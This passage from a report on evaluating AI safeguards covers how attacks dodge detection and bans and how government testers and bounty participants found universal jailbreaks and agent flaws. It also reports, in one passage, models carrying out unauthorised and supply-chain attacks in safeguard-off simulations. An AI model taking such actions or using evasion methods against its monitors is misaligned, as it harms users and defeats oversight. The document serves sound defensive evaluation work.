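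Attackers can usually make up for less informative answers by sending more queries. Whether the resulting delay is useful depends on what the defender does with the time. If nobody reviews flagged queries, an attacker who needs ten times as many only has to spend more time and money. If staff investigate within an hour and can suspend the attacker or change the safeguard, an attack that needs a day of queries may fail. A developer who counts concealment as part of the defence should be able to say how long it delays an attack and what happens during that time.

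Uniform refusals also make it harder for a user whose harmless request is blocked to tell whether to reword it, appeal, or give up. The developer could help by explaining a refusal privately after a person has reviewed it, although an attacker could then try to get the same information through the appeals process.

### Counting queries, flags and bans

A result for a query-based attack should give the total number of queries, the number that the system flagged, and the number of accounts it banned, because a change to the attack can improve one of these figures and worsen another. In Chen, Carlini and Wagner's tests, disguising the Boundary Attack's queries reduced bans by a sixth but more than doubled the number of queries. Whether the disguise is worth using depends on the price of an account.

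Counting only flagged queries can be just as misleading. According to *Rewriting the Budget*, the attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues designed to avoid flags could send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. Such an attack looks very easy if the report counts only flags, and infeasible if it counts only the total. Even the number of flags may be too high in practice. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of research on these attacks, argues that a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender.

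Evaluators also have to report what happened after the defence flagged a query. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* tested several attacks against Blacklight and counted each as a failure as soon as Blacklight detected it. Blacklight detected the competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time, while a randomised version of the paper's own attack avoided detection. Feng and colleagues let their adapted attackers continue after a rejection, which Blacklight allows, and most of them succeeded. A reader who saw only "100% detected" might think Blacklight had stopped those attacks, when a real attacker could have adapted and continued.

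Averages over successful attacks leave out the cost of the failures. If a share $p$ of attempts succeeds after an average of $q$ queries, and every failure uses the whole budget $Q$, the expected number of queries per success is:

$$q + \frac{1-p}{p}\,Q$$

HopSkipJump's adapted attack on ImageNet succeeded half the time, taking an average of 27,620 queries when it did. If each failure used the full budget of 100,000, the attacker needed about 127,620 queries per success. At $1.50 per thousand queries, that raises the cost of a success from $41 to $191. The count should also include the attacker's preparation. Feng and colleagues used about 1,000 queries to choose settings for each attack on each set of images. That is trivial for someone attacking thousands of images, but someone using SurFree on a single CIFAR-10 image would use far more queries to choose settings than to run the attack,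 which took 145 on average.

Test budgets are often small compared with the number of queries customers can send. At Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests a minute, 100,000 queries take 56 minutes and the 2,500 in the DLD tests take 83 seconds. A team should set its budget by multiplying the real limit by the number of accounts and days the attacker in the threat model could use. It should also report the success rate at several query counts, because if the rate is still rising at the end, the budget was too small.

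A developer can also lower the real query limit. If each account may send 500 queries a day, the adapted NES attack on CIFAR-10, which needs 1,540 queries, would take one account four days or four accounts one day. The same cap would make an archive with one account wait 20 days to label 10,000 photographs. The cap protects the model only if accounts are expensive or hard to create, so the test report should state what an account costs and how the team obtained the ones it used.

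## Deciding who is told what

Developers can share details of a defence with four groups: their own testers, outside evaluators they trust, people who attack the system for a reward, and the public. The groups differ in what they could do with the information and what a developer can learn from them.

| Who | What they should normally get | What the developer learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
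| Developer's own testers | Everything, including past failures | Weaknesses, early and cheaply | They tend to share the builders' assumptions |
| Trusted outside evaluators | Everything except a justified key | Weaknesses that staff missed | Details may leak, or a contract may limit what evaluators can publish |
| Bounty participants | The rules, the target and whatever customers can see | How hard outsiders find the system to break | The developer can't control who keeps or shares an attack |
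| The public | The threat model, the kind of defence and the results | Mistakes that strangers notice | Real attackers read it too |

A developer has little reason to keep anything from its own testers, who work under the same confidentiality rules as the people who built the defence. Internal tests help find problems early, but they are a weak basis for telling customers that a defence works, because inventors have a poor record of attacking their own defences.

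### What government testers received in 2025

In September 2025, two companies published accounts of unusually open tests by outsiders. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describe voluntary work with UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers mostly looked for ways past the safeguards on deployed language models, particularly universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that each work on a wide range of forbidden requests.

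The table shows what each company says it provided. OpenAI's column covers UK AISI's tests of its safeguards against biological misuse.

| Help for testers | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before release | Prototypes | Prototypes |
| Less protected models | A range, from no safeguards to all of them | Versions with certain guardrails removed |
| Design of the safeguards | Architecture details and known vulnerabilities | Non-public design details |
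| Content rules | Specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers | Internal guidance on biological misuse |
| Signals from the filters | Classifier scores | The reasoning written by the models that monitor conversations |
| Enforcement | Not mentioned | Account bans and some safeguards switched off |

Scores and monitor reasoning help testers the way class scores help someone attacking an image classifier. Anthropic adds that documentation let testers focus on promising areas instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses".

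The tests of Anthropic's safeguards covered several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to detect and block jailbreaks. Testers found one weakness that let inputs bypass early versions entirely, and Anthropic patched it. They also developed a universal jailbreak that led the company to restructure the safeguards, because patching that one attack would have left related attacks open. Other findings led to better detection. When the account appeared, Anthropic was still using the testers' latest universal jailbreak to improve its filters.

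UK AISI's work with OpenAI ran from May 2025 through the release of two products in July and August, and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. It also corrected product configuration faults that had let harmful content pass without triggering moderation.

CAISI examined a different risk in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. It had early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that could in some circumstances have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that other protections made the flaws useless, but after further analysis it found a way past those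 protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Both accounts come from the companies whose products were tested, so they are better evidence of what testers received and found than of how secure the products became. OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the full moderation system was substantially stronger by the end. It also says it used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks both to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement. A good score on that set shows that the known attacks have stopped working, but new ones designed around the improved monitor might still succeed. Testing by a second team that had no part in the repairs would give a better idea of whether such attacks work.

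### Interpreting a break found with inside help

OpenAI points out that real attackers would have neither the monitor's reasoning nor the design details, and would face account bans. In its view, giving testers this information made testing more efficient and exposed some failures that malicious users would have found much harder to reach. A break under these conditions proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how long an outsider would need to find it.

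The same test can provide some of the evidence for that second question. According to OpenAI, developing a universal attack on the full system towards the end of the project took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of moderation flags. The company concludes that an outsider developing such an attack would probably be noticed and eventually banned. Suppose, for example, that developing an attack sets off 600 flags and the company bans an account after 20. An outsider would need at least 30 accounts, and probably more because they would lack the inside signals. OpenAI doesn't give the real number of flags, so readers can't do this calculation for its system.

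Evaluators shouldn't give much less weight to a jailbreak because it was found with inside help, since only the first attacker has to discover it. Others can then use it without the skill or time needed to find it, at least until the developer blocks it. Outsiders can also make up for missing information with effort, as UK AISI did in its one-bit attacks on two classifier systems.

Developers can test whether inside knowledge helps attackers by having two similarly skilled teams attack the defence for the same number of hours. One team gets everything, and the other gets only the public interface, with bans switched on. If only the informed team succeeds, secrecy is delaying attackers, though developers can't tell from a single pair of teams by how much. If both succeed, hiding the details has achieved very little.

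Tests run with the safeguards switched off should be treated separately from tests of the safeguards. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, UK AISI tested whether the model would carry out unauthorised attacks during simulated security exercises. It turned off the filters meant to block such activity to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a later test of hacking ability, also run without cyber safeguards, and warns that the results don't reflect public use. Such tests help decide how much protection a model needs, but they don't measure how well that protection works, so their results shouldn't be quoted as breaks of it.

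### What a public bounty can show

A bounty comes closer to measuring how hard a system is for outsiders to break. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype of Anthropic's filters. They received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that made the model answer all ten, but none of them found one.

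That sounds like strong evidence, and a rough calculation shows how strong. Suppose universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate of $r$ per hour of effort. The chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$. The highest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is:

$$r = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = \frac{1}{1000}$$

So the result is consistent with a system that nobody could ever break, but also with one that yields a universal jailbreak for every thousand hours of work. Treating all hours as equal favours the defence, because an expert's fiftieth hour on a system is probably worth more than the first hours of fifty beginners.

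Anthropic then opened a newer version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions. By its count, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The prototype had refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and the newer version refused fewer, so the two results are for different defences. Still, one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours is well within the range of rates consistent with the earlier result.

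These figures are hard to compare with the government tests of the same family of filters. Informed testers in those tests found more than one universal jailbreak, but Anthropic doesn't report how many hours they spent, and they attacked later versions of the filters on different models. Anthropic regards the two kinds of test as complementary, because public bounties bring in many varied reports and specialist teams can find subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge.

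What to tell bounty participants depends on the purpose of the bounty. If the developer wants to know how outsiders would fare, participants should get what a determined customer could learn, including anything already published about the defence. If the purpose is to find as many weaknesses as possible, more information will help, but the developer should assume that anything it tells several hundred people will leak. It is usually better to share the architecture and the weights with a small group under contract.

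### Changes in outside access in 2026

Trusted evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. In 2026, governments also began to influence who received access.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5.1 had more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted users could access it directly. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American organisations had access. ITPro adds that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and that it hadn't publicly explained the decision. The British government replied that UK AISI was still working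 with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release a week earlier.

UK AISI could presumably query Fable 5.1 after its release, as any customer could. But Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that evaluators who miss the earlier test miss the period when a company can still change its safeguards before launch. The institute also lacked a less protected version of the model. A year before, Anthropic had called such a version useful for developing attacks.

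A few weeks before the launch, UK AISI reported unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, most of them by the earlier Mythos 5. For these tests, AISI had disabled the safeguards against cybersecurity misuse and allowed internet access. No public evidence connects this report with the later decision. But a developer that can choose its evaluators for each release could drop one that embarrasses it, and outsiders would struggle to tell this apart from a legal or security restriction.

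Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed official told *Politico* that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). All three had launched on 22 September, two days before the first report.

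On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the government had changed its mind and American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The public dispute had lasted less than three weeks, but that is long enough for an evaluator to miss a launch. A developer that needs an outside test before release should therefore not rely on a single evaluator, especially one in another country.

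Some private evaluators gained wider access at about the same time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". The six researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. Сизов (2026) reports these terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

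The older terms were much tighter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Readers can trust such a review more because the reviewers stated both what the company could have done and what it did.

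### What reports and papers leave out

The two accounts from September 2025 describe weaknesses in general terms and leave out the inputs that exploited them. Anthropic later gave two reasons for keeping safety information private. Malicious actors could use some of it, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The danger of misuse mostly passes once the developer has fixed a weakness, but a commercial secret may stay valuable for years and have no bearing on safety.

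Commercial redactions can remove the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) raises this problem, although it examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research rather than testing safeguards. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR then listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

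An evaluator who has seen the full version of a redacted report can tell the public whether the missing parts matter. METR (2025) did this for an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged the redactions justified on balance. By March 2026, METR (2026) was checking redactions against four set criteria, including scope. Such a review lets the public rely on someone other than the developer, but people still can't check the reasoning themselves.

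Readers' access to the evidence matters when the evaluator and the developer disagree. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers with private data agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader without the private data has little basis for deciding who is right.

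Even before any redaction, contracts can restrict what evaluators disclose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says evaluators normally get models and information intended for the public or ready for release, with deeper access when a test requires it. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. In the contract extracts, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models. OpenAI pays evaluators who accept payment and says the payment never depends on the result.

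Nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI has used its approval to suppress a bad result. But if it did, readers might never find out, so the published tests could make its safeguards look better than they are. This problem is smaller when testers have the right to disclose that a redaction or refusal took place, without revealing the secret. METR had this right in its November work with Anthropic.

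Researchers who publish attacks also withhold some details. When Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the final layer of two OpenAI models, they told affected companies before publishing, which gave them time to respond. OpenAI and Google changed their services to hinder the attack. The researchers then published the method so that others could study and repeat it, but left out the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's request.

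### How much to publish

The argument for wider disclosure is that it lets outsiders check and compare defences. A customer choosing between Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards would get little help from the companies' 2025 accounts of government testing. OpenAI gives the number of vulnerability reports it received from UK AISI, while Anthropic lists examples. Neither company says how many hours the government teams worked or how often most of their attacks succeeded. OpenAI does report more than 5,000 hours for three other campaigns that tested its biological safeguards.

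The bounty on Constitutional Classifiers was more informative, even though Anthropic didn't need to publish a working jailbreak. The hours spent, the number of participants and the definition of success were enough for the calculation above. Such details are of little use to an attacker, as are the threat model and a list of what testers knew, so a developer would need a good reason to withhold any of them.

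Outsiders can also check a test without running a new attack. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment and skills to repeat this, so OpenAI instead gave assessors its methods and detailed results. It changed the final procedure after their comments, and recorded which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected others. Reviewers working this way can catch a badly designed test, but they may miss an attack that nobody has tried.

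Publishing a working attack is much harder to justify while the system is still vulnerable. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent took a day to fix, so a short delay before publication would have protected users with almost no disadvantage to outside researchers. Fixing the universal jailbreak of Anthropic's system required a new safeguard architecture, and until that was finished, anyone with the details could have used them against the live system. If a model's weights are downloadable, the developer can't recall copies people already have, so some copies would stay vulnerable even after a very good fix.

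A rule of "publish after the fix" fails if there is no fix, which is common with adversarial examples. A developer could then keep a serious weakness secret indefinitely, although customers need the warning most when nobody knows how to repair the system. It would be better to agree on a deadline before the test begins. If the weakness remains when the deadline passes, the evaluator could announce that it exists, how serious it is and what access the attack required, but withhold the method. One of OpenAI's contract extracts already ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time for a deployed language model, and a limit of a few months would be more useful to the people relying on it.

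## Recording what was disclosed and checking the result

Labels such as "white-box" are too vague to show what a test team knew, so the team should also keep a disclosure record, which is a table with one row for each detail of the system. Each row records whether the testers had the detail, whether it is public, why the developer withheld it, how the developer would replace it after a leak, and how the testers tried to recover it.

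### A record for an invented service

Suppose a company runs an online service that labels photographs. The service adds fresh random noise to each image before classifying it, and the company keeps the weights private. The company claims that the service usually gives the right label even if an attacker has the weights and can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. It hires outside testers under a confidentiality agreement, and they fill in this record:

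| Detail | Testers had it? | Public has it? | Why withheld | How to replace it | Attempts to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, training procedure and training loss | Yes | Yes | Not withheld | Not needed | Not needed |
| Type and strength of the noise | Yes | Yes | Not withheld | Not needed | Not needed |
| Noise added to a particular image | No | No | Part of the defence | Happens with every query | Tried to predict the next draw from 10,000 earlier ones, and failed |
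| Weights | Yes | No | Commercial value | Retrain for four days, though old attacks may still work | None |
| Training images | Similar images only | No | Customers' privacy | Impossible | None, as the defence doesn't rely on their secrecy |
| Cropping and resizing | Yes | No | No reason given | Retrain | Recovered with 70 queries |
| Content of responses and query limits | Yes | Yes | Not withheld | Not needed | Not needed |

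The last column gives the company two reasons to worry. Anyone can recover the cropping and resizing with 70 queries, so keeping them secret achieves almost nothing. Nobody tried to extract the weights, so the company has no evidence that they are safe from its own customers. Rows marked "None" belong in the table because readers need to know what nobody has tested.

The record should also give the threat model, the exact version of the system, and the date on which testers received each item. The dates matter because a team that gets the source code on the last day of a two-week test has very little time to use it.

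Testers of a randomised system also need to define a successful attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, excludes randomised models partly because their outputs can vary from one run to the next. Suppose noise alone makes the service mislabel a certain photograph 5% of the time. A tester who tries 20 useless attacks on it has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of seeing at least one wrong label. The testers therefore count an image as broken only if the service mislabels it in at least eight of ten new queries.

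The company can publish the whole table, because it names each secret without giving it away.

### Combining two attacks on 100 images

The testers pick 100 photographs that the service labels correctly. They run a white-box attack using the weights, and a transfer attack using a surrogate they trained from the public description. The white-box attack succeeds on 42 photographs and the transfer attack on 45.

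| | Transfer attack succeeds | Transfer attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack succeeds | 29 | 13 | 42 |
| White-box attack fails | 16 | 42 | 58 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Together, the two attacks break 58 images, and 42 survive both. (The white-box attack also happens to break 42 images.) Robust accuracy is therefore at most 42%, because an attacker with the weights can run both attacks on every image and keep whichever works. The company might prefer to quote 58%, from the white-box attack alone, or 55%, from the more successful attack, but both figures are too high.

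To write this as a formula, let $s_a(x)$ be 1 if the service still labels image $x$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. Both Athalye and colleagues and the 2019 guidance by Carlini and colleagues recommend choosing the best attack for each image before averaging:

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{x}\min_a s_a(x) = 0.42 \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \min_a \frac{1}{100}\sum_{x} s_a(x) = 0.55$$

The figure is an upper limit because a better attack might succeed on some of the 42 photographs that withstood this one. It also applies only to this sample of 100, and the figure for the service's images in general could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

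According to the guidance, the two calculations often give nearly the same answer in practice, so a gap of 13 points suggests that at least one attack is failing on images where it should succeed.

The white-box attack is clearly part of the problem, because it should never do worse than a transfer attack. The table shows 16 images that the transfer attack broke and the white-box attack didn't, even though the totals differ by only three, which looks like chance. All 16 images have adversarial examples within the budget, and the testers missed them despite having the weights. Comparing only the totals could hide this completely. If the white-box attack had broken 50 images, it would have looked like the better attack and might still have missed the same 16.

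Carlini and colleagues suggest looking for something the missed images have in common. For a randomised defence, they also suggest fixing the randomness at one value and attacking again. If the attack still fails, the randomness isn't what is stopping it. Suppose the white-box attack in this example breaks 88 images once the noise is fixed, so the noise was the obstacle. The testers then let the noise vary again and average the gradient over 50 draws at each step. The attack now breaks 71 images, including all but one of the original 58. Together the attacks break 72, so robust accuracy is at most 28%. If the testers had stopped at the first result, they would have reported 42%.

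### Other signs of a weak attack

Croce and colleagues automated a similar comparison. Their standard test, AutoAttack, gives a warning if its black-box Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level its gradient-based attacks reached. They added the warning after testing a model whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, but the Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the reduction, which was suspicious. Running the Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one lowered robust accuracy to 7.4%.

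The 2019 guidance contains several more checks of this kind. The last column of the table gives a likely reason for a failure, which testers can compare with the disclosure record.

| Check | Result to expect | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Allow larger perturbations | Success rises, eventually to 100% | Some component is blocking the gradient, or the attack ignores a detector |
| Double the number of steps | Success stays the same | The testers stopped too early |
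| Compare many steps with one step | Many steps do better | The gradient is misleading, or the steps are the wrong size |
| Try at least 10,000 random perturbations per image | Random changes do worse than the white-box attack | The white-box attack is missing easy targets |
| Remove the defence and attack what is left | The attack succeeds | The attack has a bug, or another component is getting in the way |

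The toy classifier that rounds its inputs shows why larger perturbations are a useful check. Projected gradient descent stays at $(2, 2)$ whatever the budget. But with a budget of 3, an attacker can submit $(0, 0)$, which is 2.83 away and plainly "negative", so an attack that can't change the label at that budget must be faulty. Testers who didn't know about the rounding would at least learn that they were missing something.

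These checks also catch mistakes by developers who know everything about their own defence. SABRE, a defence that cleans images before classifying them, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. Its developers reported about 93% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is impossible against a competent attack, because changes of that size can turn any image solid grey. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under a 20-step attack. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found the cause in the evaluation code, which replaced a usable gradient with a much worse approximation. Changing one line and running the attack for longer reduced accuracy to 0%.

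The developers replied that SABRE filters noisy inputs more strongly, so an attacked input could come out cleaner than the original. They accepted that the objection about grey images was sound in theory, but said that a given attack might not find such changes. In effect, they admitted that the attack was too weak to support the claim.

Some faults are visible only while an attack is running. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) built six automatic checks for failed attacks, some of which need only ten images. They found that the versions of projected gradient descent in four widely used libraries return the last image they reach, even if an earlier one fooled the model. In one published evaluation, the attack had found and then discarded an adversarial example for 33% of the images.

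Another of their checks looks for images that fool a surrogate but not the target. For a defence based on JPEG compression, the original attack ignored the compression and used the undefended network as the surrogate. On 78% of images, it fooled that network but failed against the real defence. Robust accuracy was 74% under this attack and fell to about 1% when Pintor and colleagues included the compression.

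A warning doesn't always mean that the result is badly wrong. Pintor and colleagues found that attacks with no limit on the perturbation still failed on some images for each of six more recent defences, and concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But Yao and colleagues' adaptive attacks on adversarially trained models found almost nothing that standard attacks had missed. According to the 2019 guidance, a useless defence could also pass every check on its list, and some of the strongest defences don't satisfy all of them.

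### DEEPSEC and the meaning of "white-box"

The testers in the invented example knew about the noise but at first used that knowledge badly. A well-known 2019 study called its results "white-box" even though its attacks took no account of the defences.

DEEPSEC was a software platform for comparing many attacks and defences under the same conditions. Its developers built adversarial examples on an undefended model, then tried the same images on defended ones. They concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, objected that this was a transfer attack by an attacker who had never queried the target. Most of the defences had no robustness against the best attacks known at the time.

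Carlini had first raised the problem on the code-sharing site GitHub, in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). He compared the defences to a computer that stores its numbers in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on it, but only until somebody rewrote the malware. One of DEEPSEC's developers answered that the paper had defined its terms, assuming an attacker who knew the model fully but was unaware of any defence. He added that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a particular one is the best.

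That last point is correct, but it is a reason to describe robust accuracy as an upper limit, not to leave out adaptive attacks. The definition didn't prevent misunderstanding either. According to Carlini, a speaker at another conference quoted the paper as evidence that defences work in the white-box setting before the paper's own conference had taken place. A disclosure record would have made the mistake easier to notice, because the answer to "Did the attackers have the defence?" would have been "No" in every row.

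DEEPSEC also made the mistake of ranking defences by their average performance against all attacks. In the 100-image example, this would give a robust accuracy of 56.5%, the average of 58% and 55%. That is the accuracy expected against an attacker who picks one of the two attacks at random and never tries the other. DEEPSEC even averaged across different distance measures.

Some of DEEPSEC's comparisons also used different sets of images, because it tested each attack against a defence only on the images that had already fooled the undefended model. One attack had 134 such images and succeeded on 39% of them, or about 52. Another had 1,000 and succeeded on 16.3%, or about 163. The first attack therefore looked much stronger by success rate, even though it broke fewer images.

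Two simple checks would have shown that something was wrong with DEEPSEC's results. In one, an attacker did worse with a pixel limit of 0.6 than with 0.2, which should never happen. When Carlini ran one of DEEPSEC's attacks 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. DEEPSEC gave no error bars, so readers couldn't tell that many of the differences between attacks were too small to be meaningful.

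### What counts as a break

An attack counts as a break only if it stays within the developers' stated threat model. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences, attacking each under the distance measure for which its developers had claimed robustness. DEEPSEC instead tested adversarial training, which its developers had designed for pixel changes of up to 0.031 on CIFAR-10, against attacks that used quite different distance measures. Evaluators who go beyond the developers' claim should say so.

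The same problem arises with language models. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, even though some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A poor score may then reflect a design choice instead of a successful attack.

In the invented service, the company claimed robustness against attackers who have the weights, so successes from both attacks count. If it had claimed robustness only against attackers without the weights, the white-box successes wouldn't refute the claim. The 45 transfer successes would still count, and the company could say that robust accuracy against such attackers is at most 55%.

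A threat model shouldn't limit how attackers search for adversarial examples. SABRE's developers said that attacks that don't use gradients, including random noise, were outside their threat model. Carlini replied that anyone who can compute a gradient can also choose not to use it.

The record also needs to identify which version of the defence was tested. After Carlini's first attack, SABRE's developers added a rounding step that their paper hadn't described, and the step's gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. He broke that version by changing one line of code, and then a third version by switching off one line during the attack. Athalye and colleagues say that an adaptive attack on a modified defence must account for the modification. Breaking the old version therefore doesn't prove that the new one is weak. But the developers can't reuse their old robustness figures either,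 so they need a new test and a new disclosure record.

A break is easy to prove, because anyone with the model can confirm in seconds that an image gets the wrong label and lies within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences before publishing and offered them code or adversarial examples. Even so, when Carlini and colleagues attacked dozens of published defences for *AutoAdvExBench*, they warned readers not to treat a success as a definitive break, because they might have simplified a defence or chosen poor settings for it.

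### Letting others repeat the test

When an attack fails, nobody can confirm the result by looking at an image. Other people need the code and the model so they can run the attack again or try a better one. Under the 2019 guidance, developers should release the same model they evaluated, since results on a different one may not be comparable. They should also provide installation instructions and a single command that runs the complete defence on one input. Developers often provide code that evaluates thousands of images quickly, but such code is harder for an outsider to understand and modify.

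SABRE shows how much difference this makes. Carlini found the first bug because the code was public. When he attacked the second version on CIFAR-10, the developers couldn't supply a trained model, so he trained one himself. He broke it every time, and they replied that the fix was incomplete for that dataset. They released a trained model and further corrections in late May 2024. On 27 May, the day of the last correction, he reduced that model's robust accuracy from an apparent 90% to zero.

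Published code often doesn't run. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues found 211 sufficiently different defence papers with public code, but could reproduce only 46 after a few hours' work on each. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions. These failures make the papers hard to check, though Carlini and colleagues stress that they don't make the papers wrong. Saving the complete software environment along with the code would prevent many of them.

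A company that sells access to a model will usually refuse to publish the weights. RobustBench offers a reasonable compromise by requiring developers to share their trained models with its organisers but not with the public. If developers report results without sharing the model, the organisers mark the entry "unverified" and may later remove it. The company in the example could give its testers a frozen copy of the service and let a second team attack that copy a year later. It could also publish the code and a smaller model trained in the same way. Outsiders could then look for flaws in the method, although their results wouldn't give the robust accuracy of the real service.

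Repeating a test on a language model is harder because success is often a matter of judgement. Schwinn and colleagues note that many researchers use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but that these judges can be unreliable and a company may change a proprietary one at any time. Evaluators should therefore record the judge's name and exact version, and keep the original answers under suitable access controls so that others can rescore them.
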